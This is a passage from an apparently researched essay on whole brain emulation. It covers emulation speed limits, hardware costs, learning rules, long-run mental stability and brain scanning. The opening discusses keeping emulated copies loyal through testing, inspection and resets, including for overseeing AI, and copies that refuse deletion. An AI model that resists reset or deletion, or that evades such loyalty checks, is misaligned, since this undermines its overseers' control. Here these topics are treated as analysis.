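Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims. Their owners would save one emulation and test copies of it exhaustively, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. If its loyalties proved sound, they could make any number of copies with the same motives. They would replace each copy with a fresh one after it had worked briefly, before experience could change its values.

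A state could staff its army, civil service and police with emulations tested and reset this way. Two states that distrusted each other could exchange teams of arms inspectors and reset the inspectors regularly, so that none could take military secrets home. Shulman recognizes that a government could use this power to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. Proposals to have trusted emulations oversee AI rely on the same testing and resetting.

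Hanson replies in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values would help less than Shulman thinks and have greater drawbacks. Firms and species maintain loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, and people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains. A group that keeps returning to one saved state would also innovate less, because the copy that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each than a specialist. But Hanson accepts that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would find it a bit easier to coordinate. Sotala allows that emulations may cooperate no better than people do now, in which case mass copying would make each of them poor without giving them any power as a group.

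The disagreement is mostly about scale. An employer with ten copies could test and reset them without any superorganism. Inspecting the software is the least certain step. Staging situations would show how a copy behaves in them, but reading someone's loyalties from 170 trillion synapses would require an understanding of the brain that emulation is meant to make unnecessary.

### Divergence and merging

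Two copies begin to differ as soon as they start. They have different experiences, and even with identical input, the noise and chaos in neural activity would make them diverge. After a year they would be separate people with a shared past and perhaps conflicting interests. Resetting them prevents this but also erases what they learned.

It would be better to merge the copies' memories, but Sotala and Valpola accept that nobody knows what kind of process would leave the merged mind sane and functional. They explain that if an emulation stores memories as a brain does, spread across its synapses, a merger has to combine the synaptic changes from every copy. Each synapse may take part in many memories, so if one copy has strengthened a synapse and another has weakened it, adding the changes together could damage what both had learned.

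Sotala and Valpola suggest connecting the minds instead. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and software could add a similar number of connections between two emulations on the same computer. At one spike a second per fibre, the traffic would fill a small part of a single 400-gigabit link. But each brain would have to learn what the other's signals meant. For an implant joined to a biological brain, Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years. Some people would also refuse to be joined, to protect their privacy or their sense of who they are. Shulman suggests solving the technical problems by experimenting on copies that don't mind being deleted, which assumes that such copies exist.

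Even without merging, copies of an emulated person can share what they know by talking and writing, as colleagues do. AI instances also exchange messages, but they lose less information in the process. When instances share fixed weights, they differ only in what they have read and written, and any other instance can read that too.

### Shared mistakes

A thousand copies of one scientist could run a thousand experiments, but they would make a poor committee because they would tend to overlook the same things. If N people estimate the same quantity, and their errors are the same typical size with a correlation of ρ between any two people, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates. If ρ is 0.5, averaging the estimates of a thousand copies is about as accurate as averaging those of two independent people. Nobody can measure ρ for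 emulations yet, but it should be high for copies made recently from the same state.

Hanson expects teams to combine people with different sources of information and styles of thinking, and emulations to avoid having two members of a clan in the same social setting. This would partly address the problem of shared mistakes, but an employer could build such a team only by scanning several people. Shared mistakes also matter less where the work can be checked, as when a computer verifies a proof. Instances of a single AI model also share mistakes, so this problem doesn't put emulations at a particular disadvantage.

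### Copies that refuse to end

Someone who agrees to create a "spur", a copy that runs for an hour and is then deleted, may feel differently on waking up as that copy. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the person in this scenario has only one successor. A spur facing deletion would have to take comfort in the survival of another copy that doesn't share its experiences since the copying.

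In his reply to Shulman, Hanson suggests that an emulation would agree, before being copied, that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. The copy would remember agreeing, but it might still change its mind. Refusals could become rarer, because employers would choose to copy people who had kept such agreements before. That would make the workforce more reliable, but it wouldn't settle whether ending a copy wrongs it. If every copy refused, employers would lose the two- or threefold saving from spurs, but they could still duplicate skilled people and employ the copies permanently.

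Spurs could also retire instead of ending. Hanson expects slow retirement to be very cheap, because he takes the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. When memory is the limit, cost isn't quite proportional to speed, because a slow emulation takes up as much memory as a fast one. An owner could avoid this problem by keeping a thousand retired emulations in storage and letting them take turns on one set of chips. At today's prices, each would cost about $88 an hour for its share of the chips and $96 an hour for storage. One hour of a spur's work would use $88,000 of computing, and 20 days of its retirement would cost about as much.

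## How fast an emulation could run

The case for very fast emulations starts from the difference in speed between neurons and processors. A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, while a modern processor completes about two billion cycles a second, or ten million for each spike. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, imagines an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

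Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that an hour of an emulation's subjective time would cost about the same at any speed, up to a limit. Neurons work in parallel, so engineers can speed up an emulation by spreading its brain over more processors, with fewer neurons on each. Doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware for half the time. The limit comes when signals take so long to pass between processors that adding more no longer helps. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed.

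Comparing spikes with processor cycles exaggerates the possible speedup, because a processor needs many cycles to do what a neuron does. Simulating one second of activity in the richer reference model's five-compartment neuron takes 3.45 million operations. A processor core dedicated to one such neuron, at one operation per cycle, would run it about 580 times faster than real time. Running some operations in parallel would raise that figure several-fold, but a speedup of 10,000 times would still be hard to reach on ordinary processors, even without counting the time needed to send signals between neurons.

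### The time-step limit

A brain model advances in small time steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before. More hardware can compute each step faster, but the steps still have to be computed in order. If each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds, a model running N times faster than a biological brain has 100/N microseconds to compute it. In that time the computer has to update every neuron, deliver the spikes to their synapses and pass signals between chips.

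The sceptical memo that supplied the chip counts uses this to argue that emulations would run at roughly human speed. It divides 86 billion neurons among 20,000 H100s, or 4.3 million per chip. Updating each neuron takes 345 operations, so each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step, which takes an H100 about 11 microseconds using 16-bit numbers. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, leaving 9 for all other work. At ten times human speed, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron updates. The memo therefore puts the ceiling at about five times human speed.

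Five times human speed is too high for that number of chips, because the memo leaves out the time spent moving synaptic data. Even after the memo's pruning, and with each neuron firing once a second, every chip has to move about 31 megabytes per step. An H100 would need 10 microseconds to do this at its full rated bandwidth, but scattered access achieves only 10 to 30% of that rate, so the transfer would take roughly 35 to 100 microseconds. That limits the emulation to at most one to three times human speed. If neurons fire three times a second, the same machine might not keep up with a living brain.

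### Adding chips

The memo keeps the number of chips at 20,000 on the grounds that adding more would change the cost of an emulation. More chips would change the cost per hour of real time, but someone paying for thought cares about the cost per hour of subjective time, and Hanson's argument holds up well for that cost.

Without pruning, moving the synaptic data takes 12,000 to 36,000 chips for each multiple of human speed, so running at ten times human speed would take at least 120,000 to 360,000 chips. Each would hold fewer than 720,000 neurons and could update them in less than 2 microseconds. At $2 per chip per hour, the machine would cost $240,000 to $720,000 an hour, or $24,000 to $72,000 per subjective hour. An emulation running at human speed would cost $88,000 per subjective hour, because it needs 44,000 chips for memory and doesn't use all of their bandwidth. Up to a point, then,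 a faster emulation is slightly cheaper per subjective hour.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra hardware sped up a model with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Quadrupling the number of nodes (the machine's separate computers) from 4,608 to 18,432 made the model about 3.8 times faster, which is 94% of the ideal gain. A model of half a brain did nearly as well up to 9,216 nodes. Doubling the nodes again made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the computer could no longer fit its communication into the time it spent calculating.

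CerebroSim's task is also easier than an emulation's would be. Its connections are random and never change, so the program can regenerate them from a formula instead of storing them all. A scanned person's synapses can't be regenerated this way, and they change as the person learns.

### Signals that can wait

The memo also assumes that all chips synchronise after every step. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross a single link in the network. If every step ended with even one such message, the emulation could not run faster than about 93 times the speed of life, however many chips it used.

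A spike takes time to reach its target, so the chips emulating a brain don't have to exchange spikes at every time step. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes how simulators such as NEST, a widely used program for networks of spiking neurons, use this delay. If every signal between chips takes at least d milliseconds to have an effect, the chips can compute independently for d milliseconds of brain time and then exchange all their spikes at once. At N times biological speed, they have 1,000d/N microseconds between exchanges. With a shortest delay of 1 millisecond, the chips exchange spikes once every ten steps, and the limit set by a 1.07-microsecond message rises from 93 to about 930 times biological speed.

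The shortest signal delay limits how fast the whole machine can run. Signals between distant brain regions take several milliseconds, but those between neighbouring neurons take a fraction of a millisecond. Engineers could keep neighbours on the same chip, where messages travel much faster, but some would still end up on different chips, and adding chips would separate more of them. A square millimetre of cortex holds about 77,000 neurons, so a chip with 720,000 neurons covers a patch about 3 millimetres across. At 100 times human speed, each chip would cover less than a square millimetre, and many of the fastest connections would run between chips.

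CerebroSim deals with the problem by sending urgent messages first and the rest whenever the network has room. On average, a message is due about 76 steps after the spike, but the most urgent are due after one. In Feng and colleagues' tests, sorting messages this way made the whole simulation 59 to 262% faster than standard methods of exchanging data. Urgent messages still require synchronisation, and neither method reduces the amount of synaptic data to move.

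These corrections replace the fixed ceiling of five times human speed with a range. A machine just big enough to hold an emulation would run it at about human speed. One with ten times the bandwidth could plausibly run it about ten times faster, and speeds approaching 100 times human speed would need millions of chips and unusually fast links. At Bostrom's 10,000 times human speed, each step would last 10 nanoseconds, only long enough for light to travel 3 metres and a processor to complete about 20 cycles. Reaching that speed would require a different kind of hardware or a model that can take much longer steps.

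### What the largest models have achieved

No published run on the scale of a human brain has come close to human speed. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) cites an early run on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. *Human-scale Brain Simulation via Supercomputer* (Yamazaki, Igarashi and Yamaura, 2021) describes a later model on the same machine. It simulated the human cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, using 68 billion simple spiking cells, and ran 578 times slower than real time.

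The Fudan University model of the whole brain is faster. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu and colleagues ran it with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired seven times a second on average, and 119 seconds in the slowest runs. Schons gives the speed as 1/120th of real time for about five minutes of brain activity, which would take ten hours at that rate.

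Lu and colleagues' program delivered about 370 million spikes to synapses per chip per second. The estimate above of 12,000 to 36,000 chips for human speed assumes that each H100 can deliver 13 to 39 times as many. Newer chips should close part of that gap, since the Fudan machine predates the H100, but better software and faster links would have to close the rest. An emulation on 44,000 chips might therefore run well below human speed at first.

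Modeling neurons in more detail slows a simulation down, even when it has few neurons. In 2025, an American and Japanese team simulated a mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), a partner in the project, says the model had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, according to GeekWire. Feng and colleagues report that the simulation used 145,728 nodes, which is fewer than 70 neurons per node.

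Newer runs have focused on size rather than speed. CerebroSim has about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model, but Feng and colleagues judge it by its scaling and operations per second, not by its speed relative to a living brain. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, a team led by Markus Diesmann at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a spiking network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cerebral cortex.

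### Small circuits

Small models do run faster than life. The standard test is a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 simple neurons and about 300 million synapses. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, set the current record with four chips from the British company Graphcore. They also collected the best earlier results for each type of hardware:

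| Hardware | Year | Devices | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine designed for spiking networks | 2019 | 12 boards | 1 |
| Ordinary processors | 2022 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Graphics card (Nvidia RTX 4090) | 2023 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) | 2023 | 35 | 20 |
| Graphcore chips | 2026 | 4 | 22.7 |

The Graphcore chips are fast because each of their 1,472 cores has its own small memory beside it and can read any address there in a few cycles. That removes much of the delay from scattered memory access. The record is still well short of the 100-fold speed that brain modellers want, because a step takes 4.4 microseconds, or some 8,000 cycles, even though each core handles only about 13 neurons. Updating the neurons takes the smallest share of that time. Most of it is spent delivering spikes, and every core has to wait for the one with the most to deliver.

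When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips to eight, the speed fell to 15.6. The circuit's shortest delay equals the simulation's 0.1-millisecond time step, so the chips had to exchange spikes at every step, and the extra communication added more time than the extra cores saved. CerebroSim gained from more hardware because each node still simulated millions of neurons. Hanson's proportional costs hold only while each chip has enough to compute, as with a large brain on a modest number of chips.

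The record also would not carry over directly to a whole brain. Holding 170 trillion synapses in the same way would take about 2.3 million Graphcore chips, and far more data would have to pass between them. Power would also limit speed. The chips used 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. If every synapse in a human brain received one spike a second, the chips would draw 2.2 megawatts at human speed, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain, and 22 gigawatts at 10,000 times human speed. These figures exclude cooling and the rest of the computer.

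These speeds have increased mainly because chips have improved. Schöfmann and colleagues find that speed on this test is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the size of a chip's features across ordinary processors, graphics chips and SpiNNaker, so halving that size has meant running about four times faster.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic hardware is built to resemble a nervous system, with many small processors that each simulate some neurons and send one another spikes. In principle it suits brain models better than graphics chips do, because it handles irregular connections with little loss of efficiency and does little work when neurons aren't firing.

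*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation based on a map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections, running on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. In the first experiment, the researchers stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and only 0.3% of the brain's neurons became active. One second of activity took 54 milliseconds to simulate, about 19 times faster than real time. The same model took 4.4 seconds in Brian 2, a standard program for conventional processors.

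That speed depended on the neurons rarely firing. Wang and colleagues then made every neuron fire at a set rate. At one spike a second, the chips ran 3.6 times faster than real time, and at five, they barely kept up with real time. At 40, each simulated second took 5.8 seconds. Rates of one to five are typical of the human cortex, so those results are the better guide to an emulation. An emulation on such hardware would also slow down when its neurons fired most, unless its owners paid for spare capacity.

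Longer steps greatly sped up the quiet experiment. With steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1, Loihi 2 ran the sugar test about 80 times faster than real time. The timing was less accurate, since Wang and colleagues had to round a signal delay of 1.8 milliseconds to 2. At five spikes a second the gain almost disappeared, because the chips were spending most of their time on spikes. The 0.1-millisecond step can therefore be lengthened, but doing so helps much less in an active brain. Long steps also work less well for the richer reference model, whose equations follow the rapid rise and fall of each spike, than for these simple neurons.

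Cheaper hardware can now simulate a fly's nervous system at about its natural speed. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) ran a model of the fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single reconfigurable chip. With images of handwritten digits as input, simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 87 milliseconds on average. A completely white image caused more activity, which raised the time to 108 milliseconds and made the simulation slower than real time.

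Both fly models have fixed connections. Wang and colleagues needed this to fit the brain onto 12 chips, because they saved memory by letting connections of equal strength share an entry. If learning changed the connections, their strengths would soon differ and sharing entries would save less memory.

Analogue chips come closest to the speeds Bostrom and Hanson have in mind. In BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, electrical circuits physically behave like neurons instead of calculating in time steps what neurons would do, and they run about 1,000 times faster than biology. However, Schöfmann and colleagues note that each neuron circuit has only 256 synapses and each chip 131,072, so the square millimetre of cortex alone would fill more than 2,000 chips. A human brain would need 1.3 billion chips, and signals between them would have to arrive 1,000 times sooner than in a brain. BrainScaleS-2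 shows that electronic neurons can be fast, but not that 86 billion of them could be connected at that speed.

### The serial speed of AI

Language models also work in sequence, since they have to finish one token before starting the next. OpenAI's agents on the fluid-flow problem averaged at least 40 tokens a second each. In 2025, the chip maker Cerebras used specialised hardware to run Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, at more than 2,000 tokens a second. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces the equivalent of about three tokens a second.

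Part of the difference in speed comes from the number of steps that must run in sequence. Llama 3 70B passes data through 80 layers to produce a token. An emulated person would need about 3,000 time steps to say the equivalent of one token. If a layer and a time step took equally long to compute, the language model would produce words nearly 40 times faster.

A language model's advantage in reading is even greater. It can process all the words of a text together, layer by layer, and read a 100,000-word book in about a minute. A person needs about seven hours, and an emulation at three times human speed would need more than two. Bostrom's description of a mind that reads a book in seconds fits today's AI better than any emulation that current chips could run.

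Tokens per second don't convert neatly into seconds of brain activity, though, because a token is a unit of output and a second of brain activity is a unit of running time. A model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance, or quickly produce a summary that would take the expert an hour. If it writes 20 times faster than a person but needs 20 times as many words to solve a problem, it solves the problem no faster. Talking and reading are also not the same as thinking, much of which people do without words.

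A fairer comparison would time a person and a single AI instance on the same tasks, counting only those that both complete. The speed ratio would vary by task, which may be why Amodei's estimate for near-future AI spans 10 to 100 times human speed. Results from large groups of agents don't show how fast each agent works, because they also depend on the number of agents. Still, an emulation would need hundreds of thousands of chips to reach even 10 times human speed, while an AI instance can reach it on a handful.

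### Waiting for the world

An emulation gains less from speed when its work depends on slower people or processes. If a colleague takes ten seconds to answer a question, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a biological human waits almost three subjective hours for the reply. Cell cultures, clinical trials and committee meetings would take as long as they do now.

Suppose waiting takes up a share w of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest. Thinking N times as fast then makes the whole project 1/(w + (1 − w)/N) times as fast. If half the time is waiting, an emulation at three times human speed finishes the project 1.5 times as fast as a human, and one at 1,000 times human speed finishes it just under twice as fast. If only a tenth is waiting, the speedups are 2.5 and 9.9 times. Extreme speed would therefore matter most in work such as mathematics and programming, which involves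 little waiting.

An emulation wouldn't have to wait through the delays, because its owner could store it and run another on the same chips until the results came in.

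## Learning and mental stability over long runs

A frozen emulation couldn't do work that takes months, because it couldn't remember what happened the week before. Its neurons would still signal to one another, so it could follow a sentence and answer a question. It could also hold a thought for a while, because the brain may store working memory only as ongoing activity, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest. It would lose the thought when that activity stopped. According to the sceptical memo that supplied the chip counts, the emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer.

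Severe amnesia gives some idea of how a frozen emulation would function. Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost much of both hippocampi in a 1953 operation, could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. He could still learn new movements with practice because other parts of his brain kept changing, but a frozen emulation couldn't learn even those.

A language model's weights are also fixed while it works, but it keeps the text of the conversation in memory. A frozen emulation would have to reread its notes. At human reading speed, it would read about 1,200 words in five minutes, and by then it might have forgotten the first ones.

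Even a minimal emulation is supposed to rewire itself as it runs. Zanichelli and colleagues also grade models by whether they can keep learning for seconds, days or years.

### From milliseconds to weeks

Brains change on several timescales at once. In general, the slower the change, the less scientists know about its rules.

Neural signalling takes milliseconds and is the best understood of the processes an emulation must reproduce. Equations for it have matched experiments for decades, and the main open question is how much detail the model of each neuron needs.

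A repeatedly active synapse becomes temporarily weaker or stronger over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two simple models fit the measurements well: the Tsodyks–Markram model and one that directly adjusts the chance that a spike releases transmitter. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation very likely needs these short-term changes, which usually add only one to three variables per synapse.

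Lasting memories depend on long-term strengthening and weakening of synapses. These changes can begin within minutes and persist for days or longer, according to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025). Most models start from the Hebbian rule, under which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. In its simplest form, the synapse's strength w changes by Δw = ηxy, where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is the learning rate. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse further, so the rule alone leads to runaway growth. Brains counter this partly through synaptic scaling, in which a neuron strengthens or weakens all its synapses together. Without such controls, activity could grow out of control, as it does in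 epilepsy.

The order of spikes also affects how synapses change. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires after. The basic rule leaves out the effects of bursts and firing rates, which more elaborate models include.

Spike timing also does not easily explain how animals learn from a single experience. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey, describes a slower process called behavioural timescale plasticity, which can link events seconds apart. It helps neurons in the hippocampus learn to respond to a particular place, sometimes after one trial. Scientists are still working out the mechanism. An emulation that relied on spike timing alone would lack this kind of learning, and there may be other, undiscovered kinds.

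Rewiring is slower still. Sandberg and Bostrom report that spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, can change within hours to days, though most remain stable for months. They also report that dendrites grow and retract over months. A few brain regions produce new neurons, but this takes more than a week, so an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably omit it. Rewiring is harder to leave out because learning probably depends on it. Simulating it would take little computing, but engineers would need a model of how cells grow and fit together.

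### Finding the rules

Microscopes can show synapses in the detail an emulation needs, but only in dead tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapse again later to see how it has changed. Light microscopes can follow some synapses near the surface of a living brain for months, but they don't show all the molecular machinery that causes the changes.

Researchers can measure brain slices and cultured cells repeatedly, but nobody knows whether rules fitted to artificial stimulation also hold for natural activity.

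To work out the rules, researchers need many records of how neurons of a known type and state changed after certain inputs. The memo covers three ways to get them: brain scans, experiments on cultured neurons and molecular simulations. It expresses strong doubt about brain scans, because they average over thousands to millions of neurons and many different rules could produce the same average.

For the experiments, technicians would grow neurons from stem cells in plates of 384 small wells. After one to three months, they would stimulate the cells, wait a chosen time, preserve them chemically and read their molecular state under a microscope. At $30 to $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost about $100 million including equipment, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

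The memo suggests that a million measurements might be enough if researchers can study each type of neuron separately, but 100 million or more might be needed if the rules depend heavily on context. Sandberg and Bostrom count more than 200 known neuromodulators, which form about 20,000 pairs. Testing every pair on 1,000 types of neuron (an illustrative number) would take 20 million measurements, even with only one pattern of stimulation and one waiting time.

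Preserving a cell kills it, so each measurement shows only its final state, and researchers would have to infer the starting state from similar cells. A neuron that has spent three months in a dish may also follow different rules from one that has spent 50 years in a brain, with sleep, hormones and billions of other neurons.

A simulation would instead track the molecules inside a single spine. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues simulated ten seconds of one signalling pathway, which took about ten days on one supercomputer node, according to the memo. The memo multiplies this computing time by 100 to 1,000 because lasting changes take minutes to hours, and by another 10 to 100 to cover the missing pathways. The resulting estimate is $20,000 to $2 million per run on graphics chips, though nobody has yet adapted the software to them. This may be too low, because the memo converts the ten days into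 2,400 core-hours, which assumes the node has ten processor cores, and most nodes have many more.

A simulation records every molecule at every step, so one run might replace 10 to 100 experiments. Replacing a million experiments would take 10,000 to 100,000 runs and cost between $200 million and $200 billion, compared with about $100 million for the experiments. Researchers would still have to measure how fast the molecules react, and a model of one spine would leave out rewiring.

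Simulation would have an advantage over experiments in emulating a particular person, because engineers could rerun it with that person's variants of each protein, while experiments might need new cells for each person. Better algorithms could also greatly reduce the computing power simulations need, but cultured neurons would still take months to mature.

### Small errors over long runs

Small changes in brain chemistry can alter how people think, feel and learn. The memo cites antidepressants that change emotional processing, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) that impair memory formation, and sleep loss that disrupts memory storage. Changing one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style. Hormones and stress also affect learning. The memo concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone who had taken a drug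 for years, recognisably the same person but with a different personality and emotional reactions. At worst, it might behave like someone drunk or insane.

But brains tolerate a great deal of damage. Some people can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom add that people have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity. An emulation started from a scan of a brain's structure could therefore plausibly wake up and function, perhaps without its most recent memories.

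The evidence doesn't clearly support the memo's conclusion that signalling is robust and the rules of learning are fragile, because benzodiazepines and alcohol both act directly on signalling. A more important difference between drugs and injuries is that a drug affects the whole brain at once, while an injury leaves much of it working normally. An error in a learning rule would be more like a drug, because the software would repeat it at every synapse that uses the rule.

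Tolerance of random noise is also weak evidence that an emulation could tolerate a consistent error. Suppose a synapse's strength is off by 0.1% a day. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 6% after ten years. If they always strengthen the synapse and nothing corrects them, it ends up 38 times as strong as it should be. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer test, which requires a model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, is therefore not enough for long runs.

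An emulation that included synaptic scaling would be less likely to develop runaway activity. But scaling changes all of a neuron's synapses by roughly the same factor, so it wouldn't restore a memory or habit that faulty learning rules had distorted.

Some errors in an emulation's rules for synaptic change would matter much more than others. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (2025) tested learning in small artificial networks that saw each input for 50 milliseconds. Learning was unstable when the time window for synaptic change was about that short, and became robust only when the window exceeded about two seconds. The rate at which synapses weakened made little difference, as long as it was slow enough. These networks are far simpler than brains, but the results suggest that researchers could rank the rules by how accurately each must be known.

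The gene evidence is more reassuring than the drug evidence because healthy people carry different versions of the COMT gene, so slightly different chemistry can still produce a stable mind. An emulation might be sane and able to learn, yet gradually develop into a different person than the scanned person would have.

### A body and senses

An emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, so that it has something to perceive and act on. Zanichelli and colleagues review the arguments about how closely the body must match the original. A close match may matter because people can deteriorate when deprived of sensation or movement, their physical skills fit their own limbs, and chemicals from the body constantly affect their moods and drives. But people lose limbs, organs, sight or hearing without becoming someone else, and the brain's orderly maps of the senses and muscles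 give engineers places to connect a substitute body. A substitute would work only if the emulation could adapt to it, which a frozen emulation couldn't.

The spinal cord holds some learned control of movement but has only about 13.5 million neurons, so scanning and emulating it along with the brain would add very little to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom think a generic spinal cord might also work, but the emulation could need months of subjective time to learn to use it, and its simulated body would be practically paralysed until then. Simulating the body's chemistry also looks manageable, since it involves about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds that mostly change no faster than once every few seconds.

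Sandberg and Bostrom think a virtual world like a video game's might be enough for early tests. They expect people to find such a world confining and unstimulating over long periods, so an emulation's mental health might depend on a more convincing one. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because people can miss a 20% change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention.

If an emulation ran at ten times human speed, its simulated body and world would also have to run ten times as fast. A robot body would feel extremely sluggish because its limbs would still move at ordinary speeds.

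### Isolation, subjective age and resets

Running faster could also make an emulation lonely. If a colleague talks for an hour a day to an emulation running at ten times human speed, the conversations are ten subjective days apart, and the colleague seems to speak at about 15 words a minute. Nobody has lived like this, so the effects are unknown. Other emulations running at the same speed could provide company, but each would need its own chips.

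In a summary of his views published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson estimates that emulations would have useful careers of perhaps a subjective century. He expects minds to become less flexible with subjective age, even without an ageing body, and puts peak productivity at age 50 or later. At the speed he considers typical, 1,000 times human speed, a century-long career would be over in 37 days. At three times human speed, it would last 33 years, so ageing would be a much less urgent problem for emulations on current chips.

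Evidence from human workers is milder. *Cognitive Aging and Ability to Work*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that the brain's processing ability declines with age but productivity generally doesn't, because accumulated knowledge makes up for much of the loss. The exceptions are people with cognitive impairment and those whose jobs demand very high processing ability, a group that may include some of the researchers advocates most want to upload. This evidence doesn't cover hundred-year careers. It also doesn't separate the effects of ageing tissue, which engineers might leave out of an emulation, from those of long experience, which they couldn't remove without removing what the person had learned.

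An owner could limit both ageing and drift by resetting the emulation to an earlier saved state, but the emulation would lose everything it had learned since. Suppose it stays reliable for 30 subjective days after each reset and needs the first three to read the notes from its last run. It then spends a tenth of its time catching up. If it stays reliable for only five days, that share rises to 60%, and it would rise further as the notes accumulated.

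Each run would start from the same state and follow the same rules, so the emulation would probably drift in similar ways each time. Testers could use earlier runs to estimate how long a run could safely last. Resets would suit short, repeated jobs, but they wouldn't let an emulation build up judgement over years. A long run would probably have to include sleep if the emulation stored memories as a brain does.

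### Testing an emulation over months

Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, in which a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from a young zebrafish and predicts the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. A year is about a million times longer than those 30 seconds. Over months, even tiny errors would make an emulation's activity diverge from the original's, so testers would have to judge whether it still behaved as the original might have.

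They couldn't make that comparison directly with a person, because the scan destroys the brain and nobody can live the same year several times to show how differently it might have gone.

Animals would allow a better test. Researchers could train a group of closely related mice, scan one, and compare its emulation with the living mice for several months. If the emulation learned and forgot at rates outside the group's range, its learning rules would probably be wrong. Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if observers can't distinguish its behaviour, including its learning, from that of a real one. The test is still mostly a concept, and current worm and fly models with fixed connections couldn't pass the learning part.

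Zanichelli and colleagues also want benchmarks to include controlled disturbances, such as activating chosen neurons. Drugs and sleep loss could serve the same purpose. A simulated benzodiazepine should impair an emulation's memory, and a sleepless night should weaken its memory of what it learned the day before. If neither happened, something would be wrong with the emulation, even if its conversation seemed normal.

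Human emulations would need long test runs as well. At $88,000 an hour, running one copy at human speed for a year would cost about $770 million, and running ten would cost $7.7 billion. Even if all ten stayed well, the risk of a breakdown could still be high, because ten copies that each had a 26% chance of breaking down would all get through the year about one time in 20. A machine running at ten times human speed could finish the test in 37 days, for $210 million to $630 million per copy. The result would still apply only to the person emulated and to runs of up to a subjective year.

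## How far scanning and modelling of brains have come

Nobody can test a human emulation yet, because nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm with 300 neurons. Mapping has gone faster than modelling. Researchers now have complete wiring maps of worms and fruit flies, and mapping a neuron in a small animal costs less than a hundredth of what it did in the 1980s. But they still can't work out from a map alone how a brain would behave.

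### How to scan a brain

Technicians slice a preserved brain and photograph it under an electron microscope to produce a 3D image in which each point is about 10 nanometres across. Software then traces the neurons, and people proofread the result. They look for splits, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it has joined two neurons into one.

Proofreading takes the most labour. According to Schons, checking a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion.

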